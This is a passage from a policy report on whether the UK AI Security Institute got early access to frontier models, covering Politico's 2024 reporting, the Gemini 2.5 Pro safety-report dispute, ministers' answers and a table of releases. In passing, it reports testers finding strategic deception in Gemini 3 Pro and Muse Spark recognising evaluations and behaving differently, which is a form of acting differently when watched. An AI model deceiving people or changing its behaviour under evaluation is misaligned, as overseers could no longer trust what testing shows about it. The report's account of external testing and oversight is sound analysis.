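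The timing may also explain some of the conflict. If the secret concerned an unreleased model, the developer might have started sharing it around the time the article came out, or the four sources might have spoken some weeks earlier. In that case the sources would have been right when they spoke, and the article would soon have been out of date. The commenter's information also doesn't show that the institute had access to Claude 3 before its release, since that model was already public and Jack Clark had been free to say that the institute had tested it.

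Several organisations repeated Politico's findings that spring without offering a second source. The repetition made the findings look better established than they were. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote on 17 May that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the requested access, but attributed this to "recent reporting". The Center for AI Safety summarised Politico's article, and the MPs cited it in a footnote.

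The report is well supported on Google DeepMind, where the Financial Times had similar information, and on Anthropic, where a founder spoke on the record. The claim about Meta depends on the anonymous sources, but Clegg's remarks make it very plausible. The claim about OpenAI is the most doubtful, because it has no support beyond the four sources and the private denials may have come from OpenAI's own staff.

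### The committee's request and the government's reply

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its report on 28 May 2024, shortly before a general election, and addressed its recommendations to whichever party won. The MPs wrote that the access problems would be "a major concern" if the reports were accurate, and that failing to obtain unreleased models would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust in AI.

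They asked the government which models the institute had tested before deployment, what kind of tests it ran, what it found, in summary, whether the developer changed the model as a result, and whether any developer had declined to make a change. They also asked which models the institute had been unable to get access to, and why. If any developer had refused, they wanted the government to name the company and publish its justification.

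Full answers would have settled most of the dispute. They would have shown whether Politico was right about OpenAI, and a company's published justification might have shown what the company thought it had promised.

The committee thought the developers had made a promise. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had told it that nine leading developers agreed to work with governments on pre-deployment testing "for the most extreme risks". Most later accounts omit that limit. A company could have kept to the agreement Clifford described by offering only a test for, say, help with biological weapons. The committee's footnote to his evidence cites the Bletchley testing statement, which contains no such commitment by the companies, and the report refers only to a "reported agreement".

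Greg Clark was less guarded when he presented the findings, saying the summit had "resulted in an agreement that developers would submit new models" to the institute (quoted in Rowe, 2024). Rowe's article, *MPs on AI*, likewise states as fact that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models, a claim the committee had qualified with "if true".

Labour won the election in July, so a different government had to reply. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's response as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the recommendations. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the government said the institute was working with multiple developers but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. The government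 also said it would put the institute on a statutory footing. Whittaker's summary mentions no list of models and no company that had refused access.

In April 2024, under a Conservative government, Donelan had given the same reason for saying nothing. It is a fair reason for not discussing a test of an unreleased product, since competitors could infer from the test that a launch was close, but a poor one for not discussing Claude 3, which had been on sale for ten months by the time of the reply. Saying that the institute had not tested it would have revealed nothing about how the model worked. The government may instead have worried that publicly shaming a developer would make it harder to get the next model. Westminster Brief recorded that in January 2026 ministers were still refusing to say whose models the institute had received.

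Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, another law firm's summary, reports the government's statement that work was continuing on securing access agreements with frontier developers for testing before and after deployment. So fourteen months after Sunak announced a landmark agreement, the government was still negotiating at least some of the access agreements. That makes it unlikely that the companies had settled the terms at Bletchley. It also suggests that the access they gave in 2024 came from separate arrangements, some of which may have covered only one model.

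### Sixteen models by November 2024

The institute's position had improved by the time that reply appeared. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024), published on 15 November, covered an anniversary post in which Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute had evaluated 16 models. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced models, but did not name Meta.

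Ilott and Leung attributed the companies' cooperation to the institute's expertise and tools, and did not mention a promise made at Bletchley. Their explanation is flattering to the institute but plausible, because a developer benefits from free testing by specialists with access to national security knowledge, whether or not it feels bound by what a prime minister said on its behalf. Hersey added that the institute wanted to work with more companies and that the promised legislation would make this easier.

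In April 2024, Politico counted one company that had given pre-release access. By the end of the year, all three companies Sunak had named in June 2023 had done so at least once, counting Gemini and the joint tests with the American institute in late 2024.

The figure of 16 includes models already on public release, which the institute could test without a company's permission, so it does not show how many times developers kept their promises. The post gives no breakdown.

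Other documents narrow the range a little. The committee reported that in May 2024 the institute had released results for five publicly available models, while the institute's own October account mentions four. If the total of 16 includes those models and counts each once, at most 11 or 12 could have been tested before release. The true number is probably lower, because the institute occasionally ran automated tests on sets of public models and did not always publish the results. For the lower end of the range, the October account says the institute had conducted "several pre-deployment tests", but these may not have covered several models, since staff might test an early version of a model and then the final one.

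The total is also not enough to judge whether companies were giving access as a rule. That depends on how many frontier models they released over the same twelve months, and how many of those the institute saw before release. Anthropic alone released three models under the Claude 3 name in March 2024, and counting them as one release or three would change the result considerably. The institute published neither a list of the 16 nor a list of the launches it had missed. In October 2025, a minister gave a later total of more than 30 in an answer carried by Westminster Brief. That total, like the earlier one, covers testing both before and after deployment.

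## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the parliamentarians' letter

In spring 2024, reporters credited only Google DeepMind with letting the institute test a model before release. In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier without publishing any account of its safety tests.

### The release and the missing report

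Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), called it the company's "most intelligent AI model" and described this first release as "an experimental version". At first only paying subscribers to Gemini Advanced could use it. By 29 March Google had extended it to free users because it wanted to get the model "into more people’s hands asap", according to Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet*.

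Fortune asked Google why Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card and whether the institute or its American counterpart had evaluated the model (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). On 2 April a spokesperson replied that the model had gone through "pre-release testing", gave two examples, both internal, and said a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer the question about the institutes. Google still had not published a card when Fortune published its article on 9 April.

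Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a fuller explanation on 3 April. She said Google had already run safety tests but regarded the release as experimental. Google planned to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback, improve it, and publish a model card at the production launch. TIME later pointed out that Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users a few days before she said this.

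Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight. Most of the safety results come from automated tests of how often the model broke Google's content rules, compared with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google said the main safety limitations were that the model refused too many harmless requests and sounded "preachy". It listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks such as help with weapons or hacking, but gave no results and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". It did not mention outside testers.

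Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he gave two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or it might have finished but adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. A Google spokesperson told the reporters that any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

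On 28 April Google expanded the card to 17 pages and added the missing results. The company measures its models against "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra protections, and sets alert thresholds well below those levels as an early warning. The 9 May revision of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* reports that the model reached none of the critical levels but did reach the alert threshold for assisting cyberattacks. A model reaches the critical level in that area if it cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The March version of the model had solved four of 12 challenges set at the level of an experienced security professional, and Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level in the next few months.

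Google now also mentioned "third party external testers" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it did not name them and reported only its own results in that area.

A longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in late June. By then, newer versions of the model could solve six of the 12 hard hacking challenges. According to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, none of the reports Google published between April and June named the outside testers or stated whether governments had taken part.

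### The letter of 29 August

PauseAI UK, an activist group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, published an open letter on 29 August to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused the company of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and called the release "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories complained that Google had launched the model with no safety report, that the model card it published later had no substantive detail about external evaluations, and that the company had refused to tell journalists whether government bodies had tested the model.

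The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and to publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models. They also wanted Google to name the government agencies and other outside parties involved in testing each release, and to say exactly when they tested it.

None of these demands would have required Google to give the institute a model before launch. Google could have met the last one by announcing that the institute had received nothing.

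TIME and Nolan both counted 60 signatories. The campaign's page later listed 63, presumably because a few more people signed after the press saw the letter. Only 14 of the 63 are MPs, while 22 sit in the House of Lords, including two bishops, and 27 belong to the devolved legislatures (ten each in Scotland and Northern Ireland and seven in Wales). The signatories include Des Browne, a former defence secretary; Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner; and the Bishop of Leeds, who had asked in 2023 what sanction an uncooperative company would face.

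The campaign's volunteers had emailed their own MPs to ask for signatures. The signatories came from more than ten parties, which shows that the worry had spread well beyond AI specialists, but the list adds no evidence about what Google had done.

Both press reports wrongly date the Seoul summit to February 2024. The UK Government published the commitments on 21 May 2024, and Fortune's earlier coverage, in April, had given the correct month.

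Other companies had similar or worse records. Elon Musk's xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July. OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after launch, the same delay as for Google's first card. Meta's card for Llama 4 contained about as little detail as Google's. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because it was close by. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. That is a sensible reason for British campaigners to write to Google, but it means the letter doesn't show which company had behaved worst.

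### Whether an "experimental" model counts as a release

Doshi's defence holds only if the real launch was still to come. The Seoul commitments do not settle this, because they refer to "deploying" a model without defining the word, though they define "frontier AI" and "home governments". The signatories argued that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it.

Google's own documents support the signatories. Kavukcuoglu called the experimental version "our first 2.5 release". *The latest AI news we announced in March* listed making the model available to all Gemini users among the month's achievements. In its May model card, Google explained that April's "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was the March experimental version under another name. People had already been using the same model for three weeks, so the "preview" was not a new product that had just become ready for a safety report.

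For the purposes of the Seoul commitments, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, even though it labelled the model experimental. That label might excuse a delay if a few thousand volunteers are trying out a model, but it is very hard to apply to a product offered to hundreds of millions of people.

### The charge of late reporting

At Seoul, Google promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses, and to be open about how it assessed risks. The UK Government text sets no date for either. A company that publishes its report three weeks or even three months after launch has still publicly reported. This is Google's best defence against the charge, though its spokespeople do not seem to have used it. They instead cited the model's experimental label and said the company was fulfilling its commitments.

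In an online discussion of the letter, one participant thought that Google had not necessarily broken any commitment to report, since none had a deadline. Others replied that people naturally understand a promise to report as a promise to report in time to be useful, and that a company wanting a grace period should have asked for one when it signed. That is a fair reading of what the promise was for, but the letter's signatories would have to supply the deadline themselves, and reasonable people would choose different ones. One participant preferred a month after launch, because a launch-day deadline might lead to rushed tests. By that standard, Google's first card was on time, and the results on dangerous capabilities were three days late.

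Google's earlier promise to the American government is a better basis for complaining about the first card's content. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Nolan and Kahn recounted that these reports were supposed to include safety evaluations, covering dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them. The card of 16 April had no results on dangerous capabilities. But the wording Nolan and Kahn quoted sets no deadline either, and Google had published the results by the end of April.

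The delay still meant that, for almost five weeks, anyone relying on Google's published documents could not have known that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for hacking.

A late report could also mean that the testing was late, which would be more serious. Under paragraph I of the commitments, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it. If Google finished its tests for dangerous capabilities only in April, it may have released the model without a proper assessment. In the online discussion, one supporter of the letter said that this was the main complaint and that the publication date mattered mainly as a clue to it.

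The evidence on this is mixed. In the April card, Google wrote that it had run "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" before release, and the list that followed included evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework. In the May version, Google dropped "prior to release" from that sentence and moved the framework's evaluations out of the list. It also added that "our evaluations of Gemini 2.0 gave us confidence" that the new model was unlikely to reach a critical level. That suggests Google relied at least partly on tests of an older model when it decided to release the new one. *Gemini 2.5*, the June technical report, omits this explanation. It says instead that the company ran its full set of evaluations because the model had improved so much, and the passage does not date them.

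These changes may only be editorial. Even if Google did rely on the older results, it might have complied with the wording of paragraph I, which requires companies to "assess the risks" and leaves the method to them. The letter's paraphrase, a promise to conduct "safety tests" before deployment, is stricter. Google sets its alert thresholds low so that it can rule out danger in the next few models without testing each one, and in this case the prediction was correct. Older results are still a weak basis for assessing a model that Google was advertising as a large improvement on its predecessor.

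### The charge of silence about government testing

The letter has a stronger case here, because Paragraph VIII asks companies to explain what part, if any, governments play in assessing their models. Even one published sentence about this for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have partly met that request.

Google took five months to confirm that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute. Its spokesperson did not answer Fortune's question about this in April. The first model card did not mention outside testers, and the second mentioned them without naming them. On the day of the parliamentarians' letter, a spokesperson told TIME that Google had shared the model with the institute and with a "diverse group of external experts" that included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

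Google told the press that its models undergo safety checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", as part of its "development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most readers would probably take this to mean that the institute had tested the model before launch. But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after 25 March. Nolan's report for Fortune the same day included the statement but not the date.

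Google could have argued that paragraph VIII is about its general process and does not require a separate account of every model. The wording allows this, since the companies promised to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing "their AI models and systems". Google could also have noted that this paragraph has no deadline either. But by the end of April, Google had said only that unnamed third parties tested for some risks, which gave the public no information about governments' involvement. Commercial secrecy is a weak excuse, because paragraph VIII, unlike paragraph VII, has no exception for it, and Google was willing to name the institute once the story was in the news.

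PauseAI called this an explicit violation, but said Google's conduct under paragraph I violated the spirit of the commitments. That distinction is about right. On the most natural reading, Google breached paragraph VIII from the spring until at least 29 August. Even then, it had disclosed who had tested the model but very little about how. TIME reported nothing about what the institute tested, for how long, or what it found.

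### The charge of no access before release

The letter's signatories complained that they could not find out whether the institute had access to the model before launch. They did not directly accuse Google of withholding it, and the admission that Google had done so appeared in TIME's article about the letter.

This was the most serious of the failings for the institute, because millions of people were already using the model by the time institute staff could test it. The public would have lost much less if Google had given the institute several weeks with the model before release and then published its own report late.

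This charge also has the weakest written basis. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Bletchley testing statement obliges Google to give the institute a model. The June 2023 pledge comes closest, but it was for "early or priority access", and access soon after launch might count as priority.

The experimental label could help Google more on pre-deployment access than on reporting. If the later launch of the finished version counts as the deployment, the institute may have received the model before deployment. TIME did not report how long after 25 March Google shared the model. Google does not appear to have made this argument publicly, and it would persuade few people, for the reasons given above.

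Google had, however, fallen short of its own practice. It had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, and according to press reports from early 2024, at least one arrived before release. The institute therefore had some reason to expect the next model before release too. Ministers had also said more than once that companies had agreed to testing before deployment, and Google had not corrected them. This supports the criticism that Google let the institute down, but it does not show that Google broke a written commitment.

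Even if the institute had no early access, it does not follow that other outside testers probably had none either, although some people in the online discussion reasoned that way. Google chose and contracted with its private testers separately, and it could have given them the model first. Google told TIME which firms had received the model, but TIME did not report when.

### Gemini 3 and the effect of the criticism

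In June 2026, PauseAI UK's page for the letter still recorded no reply from Hassabis. Google had responded through its statement to reporters.

Google launched its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the launch announcement by Pichai and his colleagues, said Google had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent assessors. An MP's question in January 2026, carried by Parallel Parliament, described what the institute had received as "pre-deployment access", but the minister who replied did not confirm this.

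The safety report was also on time, and The Stack quoted from it in its launch coverage. Google had again released the model "in preview", but this time it did not use that as a reason to delay the report. This was close to what the signatories wanted when they asked for a common-sense definition of deployment, although Google did not announce a new definition or a timetable for future reports.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also gives much more detail on outside testing than the Gemini 2.5 cards, summarising what the testers found in each area of risk. One group sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found few overtly harmful answers. Another found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", which Google's experts judged very unlikely to cause severe harm in practice. The outside groups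 tested "a similar earlier version" of the model, and Google relied on its own evaluations to show that the final version was not materially more capable.

But Google did not match the findings to the testers' names in its report. A critic on Zvi Mowshowitz's AI blog could not understand the omission and hoped that the testers included government institutes. Readers could learn from the announcement that the institute had early access, and from the report that somebody had found deception, but not whether the institute was involved in that finding. Google also did not say whether the institute had a version without safeguards, or how many days or weeks "early" meant, though the signatories had asked for exact timelines.

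The institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro late, politicians and the press complained, and the institute then received the next major model early. Google also publicly named the institute at that launch, which it had failed to do in the spring. This sequence doesn't prove that the letter caused the change, but embarrassment may well have played a part, particularly in how much the company chose to disclose.

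The only evidence for this is the order of events, and some of the change began before the letter. In May 2025, three months before the parliamentarians wrote, Google announced that it was delaying the wide release of Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its *Gemini 2.5* update that month, the company said it was "taking extra time" for safety evaluations and advice from safety experts. Fortune's articles in April might have influenced the decision, but the reason Google gave was that Deep Think was advancing the frontier.

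That reason is plausible. Google later disclosed that it could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the company's critical level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though further analysis showed that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro later solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges. A company whose models are getting closer to its own danger levels has good reason to want outside testers, regardless of what politicians think. Google DeepMind was also building closer ties with the institute, and announced a wider research partnership with it on 11 December (Google DeepMind, 2025). If they were already negotiating the partnership in the autumn, early access to Gemini 3 may have been part of the same improvement in relations.

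Google does not appear to have explained why the institute got Gemini 3 before launch but Gemini 2.5 Pro after it. Without an account from Google or the institute of when they arranged the access, the idea that the letter influenced Google remains a reasonable guess.

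## What outsiders can find out about access

Neither the institute nor the government publishes a list of which models the institute has received and when, so outsiders have to piece the record together from developers' model cards, the institute's publications, ministers' answers and the press. For example, TIME reported that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and Google itself announced that the institute had received Gemini 3 early.

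### Model cards

Outsiders can learn a good deal about access from a model card. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, it disclosed that the institute had tested a pre-release checkpoint for hacking ability. The institute had also looked for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, and could read the model's full chain of thought. Anthropic did not say how long the testing took. These details come from the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of companies' safety practices by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

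The developer decides what goes into a system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over its cards, and that results from before a model's release fall under a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind also keeps the final say. But OpenAI said that some testers prefer to keep their full findings private too, including in some of the testing by the British and American governments. If a card has only a line or two about the institute, either the developer or the institute may have wanted it that way.

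Most model cards come out with the model, but some are late. xAI presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). Eight days later, the company still had not published a card (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved with a new frontier model, no later than its launch. Some of these laws are already in force and others are due to take effect. A company could arguably comply without naming any of the evaluators.

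The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a questionnaire, and the answers sometimes include facts missing from the cards, such as how many weeks outside testers had. Only five of nine companies replied in 2026, and the nonprofit has no way to check their answers.

### The institute's publications

The AI Security Institute publishes far more about its results than about its access to models. It advertises "pre-deployment access to leading AI models" on its website but does not list the models there. Because the institute can also test any model that is already on sale, readers can't tell from a published result whether it had early access unless it says when it received the model.

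Developers also have some control over what outsiders can learn about access. OpenAI and Anthropic let outside testers publish work on unreleased versions after a company review, which can lead to redactions. OpenAI's testers can publish findings about the released product without permission, but those findings reveal the least about early access.

How long outsiders wait for information about the institute's access varies a great deal. The institute published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic announced the model. Its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic published the full accounts only in September. The institute posted the same day, referring readers to the companies' websites for the details. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising those accounts, described "comprehensive pre-deployment access" and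 listed GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent among the products tested. The institute has published no results for many other models.

### Ministers' answers

MPs can ask the government directly and get a quick reply. The government took 12 or 13 days to answer each of three written questions about the institute's testing in early 2026, but its answers contained almost no information.

One parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute access to their latest models equivalent to what Google had given for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament). On 10 February he gave a similar answer when asked whether the institute had assessed Grok for harms before its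 launch (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026). Asked what information his department held about the institute's assessment of Grok, he repeated the line about a running commentary on 5 March and did not confirm that any such assessment existed (Parallel Parliament).

Some of what Narayan would not discuss in January was already public. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison from the previous November, lists the UK institute among the testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The MP had asked about each company's most recent models, which may not have been those two, but Narayan could have confirmed that the institute tested both without disclosing anything confidential.

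By the summer, ministers were much more forthcoming. Westminster Brief recorded a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. On 8 July, Narayan told MPs that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-deployment access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. When Charlie Maynard, an MP, asked whether he meant all the models or some, Narayan did not know about the first generation, but said that for recent models "we have evaluated all the core frontier models" from those three companies.

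The July exchange appears in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Readers could easily attribute it to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which held a hearing the same day and had asked the government in 2024 to name uncooperative developers. That committee's witnesses were Narayan's boss Liz Kendall and her department's top official (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)).

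Narayan's July statement is the broadest official claim about access since 2023, but he did not define "core" or "recent" and gave no dates. He also told the Business and Trade Committee that the institute gets its first look "well before deployment". Maynard pointed out that the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5, and that its results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were interim and came from a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models, and offered to send the committee more detail. Both men could be right if the institute tested every model but had too little time with some, though a compressed window is hard to reconcile with a first look "well before deployment".

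Ministers had not announced any change of policy between March and June. Narayan noted that the companies' safety cards included the institute's evaluations, so perhaps ministers felt free to repeat what was already published, though they could have done that in January too. More likely, ministers spoke about access by the summer because they were answering the charge that Britain depended on American goodwill, and the institute's early access was their best reply. In January, a full answer might have embarrassed Meta or xAI, or revealed that the institute had not received a model.

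### Press reports

Of the four routes, only the press has produced evidence of a developer failing to share a model in time. Companies, the institute and ministers generally announce the tests that took place, and none of them announces the launches that the institute missed. The evidence came from Politico's sources in April 2024 and from Google's reply to TIME in August 2025.

Nobody can force a source to talk, and a company can ignore a reporter's questions, as Google did when Fortune asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Politico published its story several weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3, and the public waited five months to learn about access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Leaks are also the least reliable kind of evidence, and private accounts of Politico's story conflicted.

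### Major releases from January 2025 to August 2026

The table lists major releases for which a company, a minister or a published comparison provides some evidence about the institute's access. "No public evidence" means that it is unknown whether the institute had access, not that the company refused it.

| Developer | Model and release | Institute's access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Confirmed before release | Burges Salmon |
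| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | Confirmed before release | Future of Life Institute, 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Confirmed before release | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Confirmed before release | Future of Life Institute, 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, spring 2026 | Confirmed before release | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
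| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by June 2026 | Confirmed before release | Westminster Brief |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Confirmed only after release | Google's reply to TIME |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Confirmed before release | Google's launch announcement |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026 | No public evidence | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
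| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025 | No public evidence | Future of Life Institute, 2025 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, spring 2026 | No public evidence | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | No public evidence | Future of Life Institute, 2025 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1, November 2025 | No public evidence | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, by April 2026 | No public evidence | xAI's system card |

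Every confirmed case of early access comes from the three companies that Sunak named in June 2023. The list is a sample, because the Future of Life Institute compares only one model per company in each edition. Many releases are therefore missing, and their absence isn't evidence for or against early access. Claude Mythos Preview is left out because a minister said that the UK institute had "engaged" with Anthropic on it before deployment, which probably means access but could mean less.

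"Before release" also covers very different amounts of time. Anthropic gave the institute an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025 and launched the model a week later. By the institute's 2024 estimates, a week is barely enough for its lightest tier of testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had before a release was between two and three weeks, but did not say whether that tester was the institute. OpenAI also said that outside tests finished after the model was already in broad use inside the company, so "pre-deployment" meant only before the public launch.

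The entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro may be unfair to Google. The outside testers on record for that model are Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, which Google named alongside the institute when launching Gemini 3. If Narayan's July statement was accurate, the institute had probably evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro too. But he did not mention the model, and neither he nor Google has publicly confirmed when the institute received it.

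### Meta and xAI

Meta has been open about many of its outside testers, though not about the institute. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing before release for Llama 4. A year later, it listed eight outside organisations for Muse Spark, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and Deloitte, and at least some testers had a helpful-only version. Meta also published findings from this testing that it might have preferred to withhold. According to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Meta investigated and found evidence that this recognition had affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations.

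Because that list is so detailed, the British institute's absence from it is somewhat stronger evidence that it did not test Muse Spark than ordinary silence would be. The absence also fits Nick Clegg's remark in 2024 that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. But some government testing stays private, so the British institute may have tested the model without being listed.

xAI discloses less. It told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks, some with a version that had no safeguards, but it did not name them. In the card for that model, xAI credits the institute with developing Inspect, the evaluation software it used for its hacking tests. Inspect is free for anyone to use, so this is not evidence that the institute had access to Grok. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company describes its testing before release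 as "largely similar" to what it did for Grok 4.

According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), outside evaluators received an early snapshot of that model, tried to get past its refusals and checked it for deceptive behaviour. xAI again did not name them, so they could have been the institute, a private contractor or both. The company does some work with governments. In its safety policy, xAI (2025) credits the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, among others, with helping to identify the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that its models should not assist with. It also says it may redact what it publishes and may give "appropriate government agencies" the unredacted versions, but it does not commit to sharing them or specify which governments it means.

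In 2026 xAI also failed to return the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, for the first time since the survey's first edition. Outsiders had learned how long the Grok 4 tests lasted from an earlier response, and they no longer have that source. Meta and xAI have released newer models that neither comparison covers, including Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.6. When Narayan listed the companies that gave the UK institute early access in July, he mentioned neither Meta nor xAI.

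### What "over 30 models" can show

When ministers give a number, it is usually the total number of models the institute has tested. On 28 April 2026 Narayan put it at "over 30 models from leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic" (Parallel Parliament). That is roughly double the 16 the institute reported in November 2024, so it had many older models to compare new ones with.

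The figure doesn't show how many tests took place before release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes testing "before and after deployment", and the total combines the two. An institute with no early access could report the same number. Narayan's next sentence was about findings that lead to changes "before deployment", so a reader could easily think that all 30 tests took place before release.

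The April 2026 total is also imprecise as a count of tests. A minister had already given a total of more than 30 in October 2025, and the institute tested at least Claude Mythos Preview between the two dates. The government has not explained whether it counts two checkpoints of one model separately.

### The argument over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. The existence of an unreleased model is a commercial secret, and details of a jailbreak are dangerous until the developer has fixed it. Even a statement that the institute has not examined a particular model could interest an attacker. The institute also needs companies to be candid, since no law requires them to tell it about known weaknesses or unpublished safeguards. Narayan called Britain's ability to get models for evaluation "very tenuous", and a government in that position will hesitate to criticise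 a developer in public.

These reasons are much weaker once a model is on sale, because the government could then give the date of access without describing any flaws in the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all publicly named the institute as a tester and have continued to work with it. The government's refusal to comment mainly protects companies that have not shared their models, because it is equally silent about companies that have. Bad publicity is one of the few penalties for not cooperating in a voluntary system, and the government has largely removed it.

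Secrecy also makes it hard for Parliament to judge whether the voluntary system works. At the July hearing, Maynard began by saying, incorrectly, that the institute was not testing any of the leading models. His committee was conducting an inquiry into AI, and that month it asked to meet the institute.

On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, to complain that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request without confirming it (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne, 2026). He said the meeting was central to the inquiry's evidence. That week the institute had proposed a date in the party conference recess, when the MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote, and he asked for a response by 15 September.

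A private meeting would have let MPs ask about access without exposing commercial secrets, but after two months they still did not have a workable date for one. Byrne did not accuse the institute of hiding anything, and the delay may simply have happened because the government was breaking up the institute's parent department at the time.

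## How the US government came to decide on British access

In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the institute had evaluated all the core frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. Three weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British until American officials had tested them. The White House reportedly dropped the request in October.

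### American testing and the June export controls

The US government tests models at CAISI under agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI made theirs in May 2026, when a spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memorandums of understanding. xAI's agreement with the US government is public, but the company has never publicly confirmed giving the British institute a model.

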